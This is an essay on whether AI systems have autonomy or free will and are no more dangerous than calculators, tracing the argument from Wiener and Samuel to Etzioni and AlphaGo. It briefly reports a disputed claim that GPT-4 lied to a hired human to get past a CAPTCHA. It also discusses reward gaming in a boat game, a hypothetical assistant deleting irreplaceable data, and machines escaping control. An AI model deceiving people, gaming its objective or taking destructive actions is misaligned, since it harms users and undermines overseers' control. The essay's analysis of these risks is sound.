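# Do AI systems have free will or autonomy, and are they no more dangerous than calculators?

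## What the comparison with a calculator claims

Researchers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could ever be dangerous on its own, rather than only when people misuse it. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, argued in 2014 that it could not, in response to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that expecting AI to start acting for its own purposes "is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations". He thought the popular fear was mistaken because "it equates intelligence with autonomy".

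The calculator claim is that AI is no more dangerous than a calculator because it has no will or purposes of its own. People who make the claim differ a good deal in how much they deny. Briggs, a blogger, argues in *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence* that computers differ from abacuses and adding machines "by degree only". A computer that ticks once a day passes through the same switch settings as one that ticks billions of times a second, so if the slow one has no mind, he reasons, neither does the fast one. That may be right about minds, but differences of degree often matter for danger. A car is more dangerous at motorway speed than at walking pace, though the difference is only one of degree. Some experts also accept the idea behind the claim. When Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 37% agreed that future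 AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine does harm on its own account only if it has a will or goals of its own.
2. Intelligence does not bring a will or goals with it.
3. Present machines act only on human direction.
4. Therefore AI is no more dangerous than a calculator.

Premise 1 is conceptual and depends on what "on its own account" and "goals of its own" mean, so no experiment could settle it until someone has fixed those meanings. Hardly any machine has goals of its own if it must have chosen them for itself, but a chess program has one if any goal that its behaviour serves counts.

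Premise 2 is partly conceptual and partly empirical. One can describe a very capable problem-solver that wants nothing, and to that extent intelligence and goals are separate ideas. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Pinker adds that the megalomania of despots comes from natural selection in one species of primate and is not "an inevitable feature of intelligent systems". But it could still be common without being inevitable. Finding out whether the methods engineers use to make machines intelligent also give them goals requires examining those methods. Yampolskiy (2021), who catalogues and rejects sceptical arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*, seems right to list among the "technical objections" the idea that drives for self-preservation and control must be programmed in.

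Premise 3 is an empirical claim about AI systems at a particular time. Etzioni was writing about programs that, he said, could not read elementary school textbooks or pass science tests for fourth-graders. Disputes over this premise tend to become disputes about records of what a system did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that the language model GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots off a website, hired a human online and lied to him about being a robot. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), calls the story "wildly misleading" and uses the transcripts of the experiment to argue this. Such transcripts are the right kind of evidence, and they have to be gathered again for each new kind of system. Premise 2, if true, would make this work unnecessary for the sceptic, because it implies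 that more intelligence will not change the answer.

Even if all three premises are granted, they show at most that present machines do no harm on their own account. Concluding that these machines are "no more dangerous than a calculator" requires the further assumption that any two things without a will are equally safe, but a chainsaw is more dangerous than a calculator and neither has a will. Etzioni did not draw that conclusion. His sentence concerns machines that act for themselves and leaves misuse and accident aside, and the list of his articles at the University of Washington includes one from 2018 entitled "Should AI Technology be Regulated? Yes, and Here's How". An essay in The Wire Science separates the two claims more explicitly, calling a chatbot "merely a calculator" with "zero chance" of rebelling in an act of free will, but predicting that such systems will kill people once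 someone trusts them with medical advice or a suicide hotline.

### The machines in question

A pocket calculator follows rules that its designers wrote out in full. Most current AI systems are instead built through machine learning. Engineers choose an objective, such as a high share of correct answers or a high score in a game. They then run a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers inside a program, often billions of them, so that its output better meets that objective. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and often nobody can work out afterwards what they are.

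In reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, a program tries actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. The scoring rule as written shapes the behaviour, and it may not quite match what the engineers intended. Milton Mueller, a technology policy scholar at Georgia Tech whose work Neuroscience News describes, gives the example of a boat-race video game in which a program collected more points by circling the course than by trying to win.

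A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to answer people helpfully. Meelis Kull, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, says in ERR News' *AI professor* that the chatbots in everyday use still wait for instructions from humans. This is a modern form of premise 3.

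The premise is harder to apply to a language-model agent. Loosely, an agent is a system that selects actions for their effects on its surroundings, though researchers dispute exactly what qualifies. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Ordinary software gives the model a task, the model writes a command (search the web, run this program, send this message), the software executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. One human instruction may set off hundreds of these steps, so a person directs the task but not each step. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines general-purpose AI agents as systems that can "autonomously interact with the world, plan ahead, and pursue goals".

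### Autonomy of means, autonomy of ends and Kant's sense

Whether that agent is autonomous depends on who is using the word. Totschnig explains in *Fully autonomous AI* that autonomy in AI and robotics generally means operating without human guidance, with the goal assumed to be fixed. A self-driving car counts as autonomous because it can choose suitable manoeuvres in situations nobody scripted, although its purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, comes from outside. This is autonomy of means, the ability to choose how to reach a given goal without step-by-step direction. A taxi driver exercises it when a passenger gives an address and leaves the route to her.

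Totschnig says philosophers find this notion "oddly weak" because by autonomy they usually mean the ability to choose one's own goal. This is autonomy of ends, which the taxi driver shows when she gives up driving to train as a nurse. Nobody assigned her the new goal, and her old goal did not require it.

Totschnig describes this second ability with Immanuel Kant's phrase "give oneself the law", but Kant required more than changing one's ends, because the law has to hold for everyone. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, Kantian autonomy presupposes the capacities to assess critically any proposed reason for action and to be moved by reasons that do not depend on one's present desires and values. A cashier governs himself by such a reason if he returns a customer's accidental overpayment because he thinks nobody should profit from such mistakes, even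 though he could use the money and would never be caught. A man who drops his savings plan for a gambling habit has changed his ends, but Kant would not call him autonomous for it. Outside the Kantian tradition, the word also has a looser sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulation.

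Some writers would not call any machine autonomous. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, and that robots have none of these and should be called independent instead. A care robot can remind a patient to take a pill but cannot judge whether the reminder is right. The practical worry is that people who call a machine autonomous may stop taking responsibility for what it does. Dominik Schlienger similarly says in the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* that talk of autonomous machines obscures human action. Both have a point about responsibility, but renaming a care robot doesn't change what it can do unsupervised, and a nursing home would still want to know what that is.

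Autonomy may also come in degrees. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Wheeler describes an analysis by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. On her analysis, an entity's autonomy depends on how far its own past experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise from within instead of from an outside design, and how far the entity can reflect on them and change them. A calculator scores zero on all three scales, since the same keys give the same digits whatever its history. A system that learns scores above zero on at least the first. Wheeler thinks that even an entity with high scores on all three would not be fully autonomous unless it could arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of evidence.

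Etzioni's claim must be about autonomy of ends, since a self-driving car would refute a claim about autonomy of means. His opponents agree with him more than the quarrel suggests. Wheeler starts from the intuition that a machine would have to be fully autonomous, with self-generated goals, before the catastrophe of science fiction became a threat, which is close to premise 1. Yet according to Totschnig, the predominant view in the literature on long-term AI risk, the work of worried writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an artificial agent would not change its final goal at all. It would judge every option by its current goal, and by that standard replacing the goal would nearly always be a bad choice. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision‑Making*, explains that people infer from this that anyone who wants such a machine to be friendly must work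 out how to write friendliness into its goal. Totschnig disputes the predominant view and thinks that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal. But the writers he disputes fear a machine without autonomy of ends, so they reject premise 1, at least when "goals of its own" means goals that the machine chose.

### Free will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* describes free will as a philosophical term for a capacity of rational agents to choose a course of action from among various alternatives, and notes that philosophers dispute which capacity this is. Much of the dispute concerns determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix every later one.

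Suppose a woman orders tea because she prefers it, and nobody forces her. Compatibilists hold that her choice can be free even if her upbringing and the state of her brain made it certain, so long as it came from her own preferences and she was in control of what she did. She can be in control without controlling every cause. Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the example of a footballer who allows for the wind and scores from a free kick. The wind affects the shot, but the player still controls it. Indeterminist philosophers, called libertarians in the literature (the word has nothing to do with politics here), also require that she could have ordered coffee with the past exactly as it was. In their view, according to the Information Philosopher's *Free Will*, indeterminism makes free will possible.

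The choice between these senses matters to arguments about machines. The University of Cape Town essay denies that AI has free will because programming and external inputs determine its actions. An indeterminist can accept that reasoning, but a compatibilist cannot, because compatibilists hold that determined actions can still be free. To persuade a compatibilist, a sceptic would have to show that the machine lacks preferences, alternatives or control. The randomness in a language model's choice of words does little to support free will on either view, since software usually draws its random numbers from a deterministic procedure, and adding a random number function to a calculator would not make it freer.

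It is also unclear how much free will has to do with danger. Free will usually matters in ethics for deciding who deserves praise or blame. Wheeler says that a self-driving car is not a blameworthy moral agent, and few would disagree, but that does not make the car any less dangerous to pedestrians.

### Misuse, accident and the pursuit of an objective

Misuse starts with a person who intends harm. Briggs, who likens AI to adding machines, grants that computer models "surely can" pose a threat when bad people put them to evil use. Yampolskiy considers the deliberate design of a malevolent AI the strongest argument against the sceptics, because one may hope to prevent any particular mistake, but "nothing could be done" about someone who sets out to build a dangerous system. That phrase is an overstatement, since police and export controls can stop some of these people. Still, the argument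 holds even if the machine has no will, and a fraudster gains far less from a calculator than from a program that can write ten thousand persuasive letters.

In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system fails at its job. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary findings that Wheeler summarises, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that emergency braking was needed, but engineers had left the car without automatic emergency braking because they feared false alarms would make it drive erratically. Calculators can have faults too, but faults in trained systems are harder to find by testing. Wheeler cites an image classifier that labelled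 cars correctly until researchers altered a few pixels, too slightly for the eye to notice, and it then mislabelled them.

Harm through the pursuit of an objective is the contested kind. The system performs well on its objective, but the way it does so causes damage. Kull imagines an algorithm instructed to stop global warming that concludes it should immediately shut down all oil platforms and economic activity more broadly. No one is malicious, and the algorithm does not fail by the measure in its instructions. Mueller would not treat this as a separate category. He regards the circling boat as a glitch in the reward structure, not a sign of autonomy, which would make it one more accident. He is right that the flaw lay in the scoring rule, but the two kinds of harm need different remedies. A more capable driving system would have recognised the woman with the bicycle, whereas a more capable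 player of the boat game, scored by the same rule, would only circle more efficiently.

It therefore matters why someone calls present systems safe. The interim *International Scientific Report* recorded broad agreement among experts in 2024 that the general-purpose systems then known posed no significant risk of escaping human control, which it attributed to their limited capabilities. That reason stops applying as capabilities grow. Etzioni's reason, that machines have no purposes of their own, would hold however capable they became, provided that a purpose supplied by someone else could not do the same damage.

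## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener in 1960

The argument that machines are safe because they have no will is much older than Etzioni's version. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made it in *Science* in September 1960, in a reply to an article by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener's evidence included the kind of program Samuel had written, which learned to play checkers (draughts) better than its author.

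### How the program learned

Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer needed only 8 or 10 hours of playing time to become a better player than its programmer. He gave it the rules, a "sense of direction" and a list of board features that he thought might be related to winning. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered or, for most of them, whether having more of it was good or bad.

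To choose a move, the program looked ahead through its own legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its answers to those, and so on. It searched at least three moves deep in the opening, and deeper when captures were pending. Searching to the end of the game would have meant examining perhaps 10^40 choices, so the program stopped earlier and scored the boards it had reached. To score a board, it measured each feature as the difference between the two sides, multiplied that difference by a weight, and added up the results.

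It then worked backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. A move that led to a board worth +100 if the opponent blundered, but −70 if he replied well, counted as −70. Programmers call this minimax.

The program learned by changing the weights. It saved the score of each board that came up in play, and at its next turn it compared that score with the one it got by looking ahead from the new position. The later score drew on more of the game, so it was more reliable. If it was lower, the saved score had been too high and the features that had counted against the position should have weighed more, while if it was higher, the features in the position's favour should have.

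A version with two features and invented numbers shows the effect. Piece advantage is the number of the program's pieces minus the opponent's. Mobility is the number of squares its pieces can move to, again minus the opponent's. Suppose that at the start

score = 8 × piece advantage + 1 × mobility

and that the program has two moves to choose from. Move A wins a piece but leaves its own men cramped. Move B wins nothing but opens up the board.

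| | Piece advantage | Mobility | Score with mobility weight 1 | Score with mobility weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | +1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Move B | 0 | +3 | 3 | 6 |

With a weight of 1 on mobility, the program plays A. The opponent replies, and the look-ahead now shows that the best position the program can reach is a piece down with a mobility of +1, which scores −8 + 1 = −7. The saved score was 4, so the error is −7 − 4 = −11. Mobility had correctly counted against the move, so its weight goes up, say to 2. If the same choice comes up again, the program plays B.

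In this example, the programmer supplied the rules, the search, both features and the procedure for correcting errors. The learning changed one number, which was enough to change the move. Samuel's actual program set its weights less directly, using a running record of how often the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of the error.

Samuel did not let the program change the weight of 8 on piece advantage, because this term helped to define the task. If he reversed its sign, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and the same learning procedure would only make it better at giving pieces away.

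The full program had 38 features besides piece advantage. It used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve. For practice it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. Over the first 28 test games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them did so again later with their signs reversed. Samuel had to run the program to find out the later weights because he could not have read them off his code.

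Samuel still wrote the list of features himself, though, and it limited how much the program could improve. In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he wrote that this kind of learning soon reached a plateau because the "man-generated list" was inadequate, and that he had made no progress in getting the program to invent its own features. He called himself "not a very good checker player". W. F. Hellman, the world champion, beat the program in all four games they played by mail in 1965, though a hurried game over the board ended in a draw.

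### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the view, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He thought people often took this to mean that they could interfere with any man-made machine whenever they liked, and so they made light of the danger.

Wiener used checkers as his counterexample. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a little more than Samuel's own figure, the learning machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. Opponents found them original, both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. Wiener concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. Samuel's control was no longer complete because he couldn't predict what the program would do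 next, though he could still stop it or reset it by hand.

Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and be dangerous as a result. They need not be more intelligent than people, because they are already faster and more precise. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built. But if they work out how the machine does its task only after it has finished, they are too late to prevent harm, like a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react.

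Wiener used a medical comparison to answer the suggestion that someone could always switch the machine off. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because his body gives him no information about its position. Similarly, a working off switch does not help an operator who cannot tell when to use it.

The last step in Wiener's argument concerned the purpose given to the machine. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that controls the launch of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points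 even if the country did not survive. He wrote that if people cannot interfere once such a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The bottle factory is an odd example for the point about speed. Six months gives the owner plenty of time to check the warehouse, and a bad target combined with his own inattention ruins him. The war machine is a better example, because its target is wrong and there may also be no time to correct it.

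Wiener compared machines to slaves. Slave owners, he wrote, want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. He also thought that as machines operate at a higher level, the world comes closer to the catastrophe that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted, in which machines take control of mankind.

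### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's answer appeared on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. In the checkers program, winning was Samuel's intention, and keeping the pieces mobile was a subsidiary one, whose weight the program adjusted according to how its games went. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines, a choice compatibilists would reject.

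Samuel held this view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in Fortune, reported that by 1964 the program was consistently beating him. Samuel attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed. He expected programs to rewrite their own rules and machines to design more powerful machines, but he insisted that none could do so until someone had shown it how. He argued that people would have to understand more to do this, and that their control would grow with their understanding. He acknowledged one apparent exception, an artificial brain as complex as the human one that acted independently of people. He guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

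Samuel's argument about understanding is better than the one about will, because it deals directly with control. It worked fairly well for checkers, where he had picked every feature himself. But in 1959 he had set aside another approach, starting with a randomly connected network and shaping its behaviour through reward and punishment, because practical devices of that sort seemed a long way off. Most current AI systems, including language models, descend from that approach. Their builders can train a network to do a task without first understanding how anyone does it, so greater capability no longer guarantees the greater understanding Samuel was counting on.

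In March 1981 Samuel returned to the dispute in comments he sent to P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, on one of Wiener's earlier and calmer papers. Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later shown "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that people who shared Wiener's outlook did civilization a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". In another draft of the comments, headed *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without a catastrophe gave that judgment some support. However, Samuel also remarked that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist, so some of what Wiener feared could not yet have happened.

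### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The idea that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to guard against exaggerating the engine's powers, noting that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing at first and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake.

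The mathematician Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in his 1950 essay "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect from them. According to Halpern, who defends Lovelace in The American Scholar, Turing also made the more legalistic point that she wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do, but not that it can do *only* that. Halpern calls this argument shabby, and he is probably right about her meaning, since an engine that originates nothing can presumably do only what it is ordered to do.

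He also gives little weight to surprise as evidence that a machine thinks. When a conjuror promises to make an elephant disappear, the audience is surprised if it vanishes, and also surprised if the curtain opens and the elephant is still there. Their surprise reflects what they expected and reveals very little about the elephant. That seems a fair reply to the question of whether computers think or originate anything. But whether computers are dangerous depends on what the people in charge expect them to do.

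Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "put in". Someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator has put in the answer, in the sense that it follows from the keys he pressed and the way the device works, but he may not know what it is. Samuel put in the weights of his checkers program in the same sense, and to that extent he and Lovelace were right. But he didn't know the weights beforehand, and Wiener's argument depends only on that. Wiener later discussed Samuel's program by name in *God and Golem, Inc*, where he asked whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature", as Samuel was doing when he lost to his program.

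### Whether the lack of a will answers Wiener

Even if Samuel was right that no machine has a will, Wiener's points about foresight, speed and badly chosen purposes still hold, because none of them relied on a will. Samuel's program still beats him at checkers, and machines still act faster than people can follow. In Wiener's examples, the war machine still wins on points and the owner of the bottle factory still goes bankrupt. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even describe what would cause the trouble. The owner intended to make money but specified maximum productivity, and everything the factory then did derived from that instruction.

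Samuel's premise does count against other parts of Wiener's article. The passage about slaves and masters makes little sense unless machines have something like wishes that conflict with ours. Wiener also retold two stories. In one, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman frees a genie that has a will of its own and has vowed to kill him. In the other, the sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowns because his enchanted broom keeps fetching water as ordered. Only the story of the broom fits Wiener's argument, but the genie suggests a machine with a will, so it is understandable that Samuel responded to that idea.

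Wiener had accepted the premise earlier. In the paper that Samuel reviewed in 1981, he had written that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted the sentence and called its conclusion "still valid". The bottle factory is such an embodiment. By 1981 Samuel's complaint was mainly about blame, but in his 1960 article Wiener was warning the people who set the machines going, not really blaming the machines.

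Halpern concedes still more in his defence of Lovelace. He denies that any robot will ever decide anything, and he places all responsibility on programmers and commanders. Yet he also makes points in The American Scholar that Wiener could have agreed with. He writes that a designer who adds enough layers of processing may be unable to foresee what a system will do, that its actions may horrify the designer, and that nobody could correct a missile-defence system at the moment of use. He adds that robots will do what we have told them to do, which is "not necessarily what we want them to do".

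The psychologist Ulric Neisser went further and saw the lack of human motives as part of the danger. If machines thought as people do, he told Burck, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer pursues only the problem it is given, while people have many motives at once. We expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody anticipated. A human manager at the bottle factory would presumably stop the line when the warehouse filled up, even if his instructions didn't mention warehouses.

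An adequate answer to Wiener would have to show that people can foresee what their machines will do, or can stop them in time. Burck made a start by pointing out that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a company that left its judgments to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. The point about competitors is reasonable for a bottle factory, since other firms can learn from one owner's bankruptcy. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about the war machine, which might do irreparable damage the first time anyone used it.

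## AlphaGo and Etzioni's case that intelligence is not autonomy

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go is a board game with far more possible positions than checkers or chess. Etzioni made AlphaGo his main example of a machine that is intelligent but not autonomous. GeekWire (2016) reported that in a talk in Seattle that November, he called it "nothing more than a fancy calculator" and said the same of every other AI system built up to then.

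### Etzioni's argument

Etzioni made this argument in a 2014 essay, which The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) quotes at length. He says people who fear AI assume that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. He believes intelligence and free will are entirely different, and that AI systems, like calculators, need human input and directions. His example then was Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* but showed no desire to play *Wheel of Fortune* next. He also quoted the philosopher John Searle's remark that Watson didn't know it had won. That remark is about consciousness, and Watson beat its opponents whether or not it knew.

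Etzioni developed the distinction in a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, published as *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017). He called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal", meaning that a thing can have a lot of one and very little of the other, and he sorted his examples into a two-by-two table. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night have high autonomy and low intelligence. AlphaGo is in the opposite corner, with high intelligence and essentially no autonomy, because it can choose only which move to make and can't decide to play another game. People ordinarily have both, which is why we expect the two to go together. A pocket calculator would fit in the last corner, with little of either. Computer viruses belong in the same corner as the teenagers. He said that they are not intelligent and that their danger comes from their autonomy, since they copy themselves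 from one machine to the next.

The examples do show that intelligence and autonomy can each exist without the other, but the meaning of "autonomy" changes between them. In the essay it means having goals and a will of one's own, which is autonomy of ends. A computer virus has no goals or will of its own, because its author decided what it would do. It is autonomous only in that it spreads without anyone steering it. Etzioni also said that his seven-year-old son was more autonomous than any AI system because the boy could cross the street and speak English, which has more to do with the range of things he can do.

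Computer viruses are a problem for the claim that AI systems are no more dangerous than calculators. If viruses are dangerous because they are autonomous, and being autonomous means running unsupervised, then a machine can be dangerous without choosing its own goals. Etzioni's comparison to calculators reassures people about machines that choose their own goals, but his table attributes the danger to machines that run unsupervised.

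Even if intelligence and autonomy are separate, engineers may still build machines with both. Readers of the forum LessWrong made this point within days of the essay, in the thread *Etzioni* (SeekingEternity, 2014). A commenter called Kawoomba argued that a general problem-solver used as a tool needs only one programming loop to become an agent, and another pointed out that a machine can do plenty of harm with goals that people gave it. A third, chaosmage, thought Etzioni was right not to equate intelligence with autonomy, but wanted a far more rigorous argument that general intelligence brings autonomy with it. Language-model agents now work roughly as Kawoomba described, though engineers needed years of further work on the models before the loop was very useful.

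### What he conceded

Etzioni thought AI needed safeguards. He described a weapon that launches itself, flies halfway across the world and kills somebody as the stuff of nightmares. It frightened him because no human would be in the loop, whereas he thought more intelligence in weapons might save civilians. He wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch. Nobody asks for that on a calculator, so he must have thought some AI systems could do serious damage if they kept running. He also wanted the law to treat an AI system's actions as those of its operator or manufacturer, so that "My AI did it" would be no excuse.

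In an interview the year before, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni proposed AI "guardians", programs that would monitor other programs. His example was loan-processing software that might discriminate by race without using race as a variable, because postcodes and other data can stand in for it. He said a person would find this very hard to detect. The problem is close to Wiener's complaint about checkers programs, because the bank owns the software and can switch it off but doesn't know what it is doing.

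Etzioni concedes in the lecture that a machine with no purposes of its own can do harm. He imagines telling the assistant on his laptop to reduce the disk space in use. It obeys by deleting a dataset of about 15 gigabytes that took him years to assemble and that he had not backed up, along with a funding proposal and all its copies. The problem is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, though the loss is smaller. Etzioni uses the story to argue that machines lack common sense and so cannot tell what is harmful.

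### How AlphaGo chose a move

Samuel's checkers program scored boards by weighted features. That method had never worked well for Go, where a player typically has around 250 legal moves each turn and programmers could not find features that reliably distinguished good positions from bad. DeepMind instead used neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic.

One of them, the policy network, proposed moves by assigning a probability to each possible move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it picked the human's move a little more than half the time. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves it had played in games it won more likely. DeepMind used those games to train the value network, which estimated who would win from a given position.

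A tree search combined the two. Starting from the position on the board, the program followed one line of play after another into the future. At each step along a line it took the move with the highest total of, in slightly simplified form,

average result so far + policy probability ÷ (1 + number of times examined)

where results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. When the line reached a new position, the program scored it with the value network and also by playing the game out quickly to the end, and it averaged the two scores. It then used this score to update the average result of every move along the line.

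Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.2. With no results yet, A has the higher total, so the program examines it first. The resulting position scores −0.2, which is slightly bad. A's total is now −0.2 + 0.6/2 = 0.1, below B's 0.2, so the program examines B. That position scores +0.3, and B's total becomes 0.3 + 0.2/2 = 0.4, so the next line of play starts with B again. After many thousands of such lines, AlphaGo played the move it had examined most often. The policy network kept it from spending time on hopeless moves, and the value network let it evaluate positions without relying entirely on playing games out.

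Calling AlphaGo a "fancy calculator" is accurate in some respects. It did only arithmetic on a board position, and its output was a point on a 19-by-19 grid. Aja Huang, a DeepMind engineer, sat opposite Lee and placed its stones. The program would have done nothing if nobody had set up a board.

People trust a calculator because it gives exact answers by a method its makers understand. AlphaGo gave estimates, using numbers that nobody had chosen or could interpret. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many commentators but proved strong. The policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that led the program into a losing position. The best available indicator of how AlphaGo was doing, the value network's estimate of its chance of winning, was then badly wrong for several moves. Demis Hassabis,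 the head of DeepMind, said afterwards that the estimate was still about 70% when AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, and collapsed only around move 87.

AlphaGo also had some autonomy of means. DeepMind gave it the goal of winning, and it chose the moves itself. Etzioni acknowledged this when he said that its autonomy was restricted to choosing moves. The restriction came from the setting, because a Go program can act only on the board.

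### What the successors could do

Etzioni told his audience to imagine meeting AlphaGo at a party and asking whether it could play poker, cross the street or explain the game it had just won. The answer each time would be no. These limits come mostly from its training. DeepMind had trained it only on Go positions, and it had no way of producing words.

Later programs removed many of these limits. Two weeks after the lecture, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing itself and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. That December, AlphaZero used the same general method to learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. In 2019, MuZero learned those three games and 57 Atari video games. It had no simulator of each game to search with, so it learned to predict the consequences of its moves and searched through those predictions.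 AlphaZero and MuZero still had to be trained separately for each game, so a copy of AlphaZero that had learned chess could not play Go. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, used one network with a single set of numbers for some 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It was often worse at them than a specialised program.

AI's language abilities have followed a similar course. In the 2016 interview, Etzioni told Scientific American that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can. His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could pass an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams entered, and none scored above 60% even on the multiple-choice questions. Three years later the institute's program, Aristo, scored over 90% on questions of that kind. A current language model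 can explain the rules of Go and poker and discuss a game move by move. Etzioni's term "savant" fit the AI of 2016, but it would have been a mistake to rest a lasting argument on it.

Etzioni's remark that AlphaGo couldn't decide to play another game has held up better. Engineers chose whether MuZero played Go or *Space Invaders*. DeepMind's programs became much more capable without developing preferences about what to play, as one would expect if intelligence is not autonomy. Still, DeepMind wasn't trying to build a program that chose its own games, so the lack of one is little evidence that it's impossible. A programmer could add a short routine that makes a program switch, unprompted, to whichever game it is improving at fastest. Samuel would have said that the programmer chose for it by writing the routine. That may be so, but the programmer might not know which game it would be playing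 a few days later.

Etzioni did not always treat the distinction as settling the question. He conceded to Scientific American that it was "absolutely" possible that AI would spell doom for the human race within a thousand years. In a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he listed warning signs. One was fully self-driving cars, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Others included AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Success at the full test would come too late to serve as a warning. He expected ample time after the first signs to design off switches and decide what AI must never do.

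These warnings fit poorly with the comparison to a calculator. If greater intelligence never brings the kind of autonomy that matters, better driving and diagnosis are no more alarming than a faster calculator. Etzioni seems to have been calm partly because machines could still do so little in 2016, and that reason is much weaker now.

### Calculators that have not taken over the world

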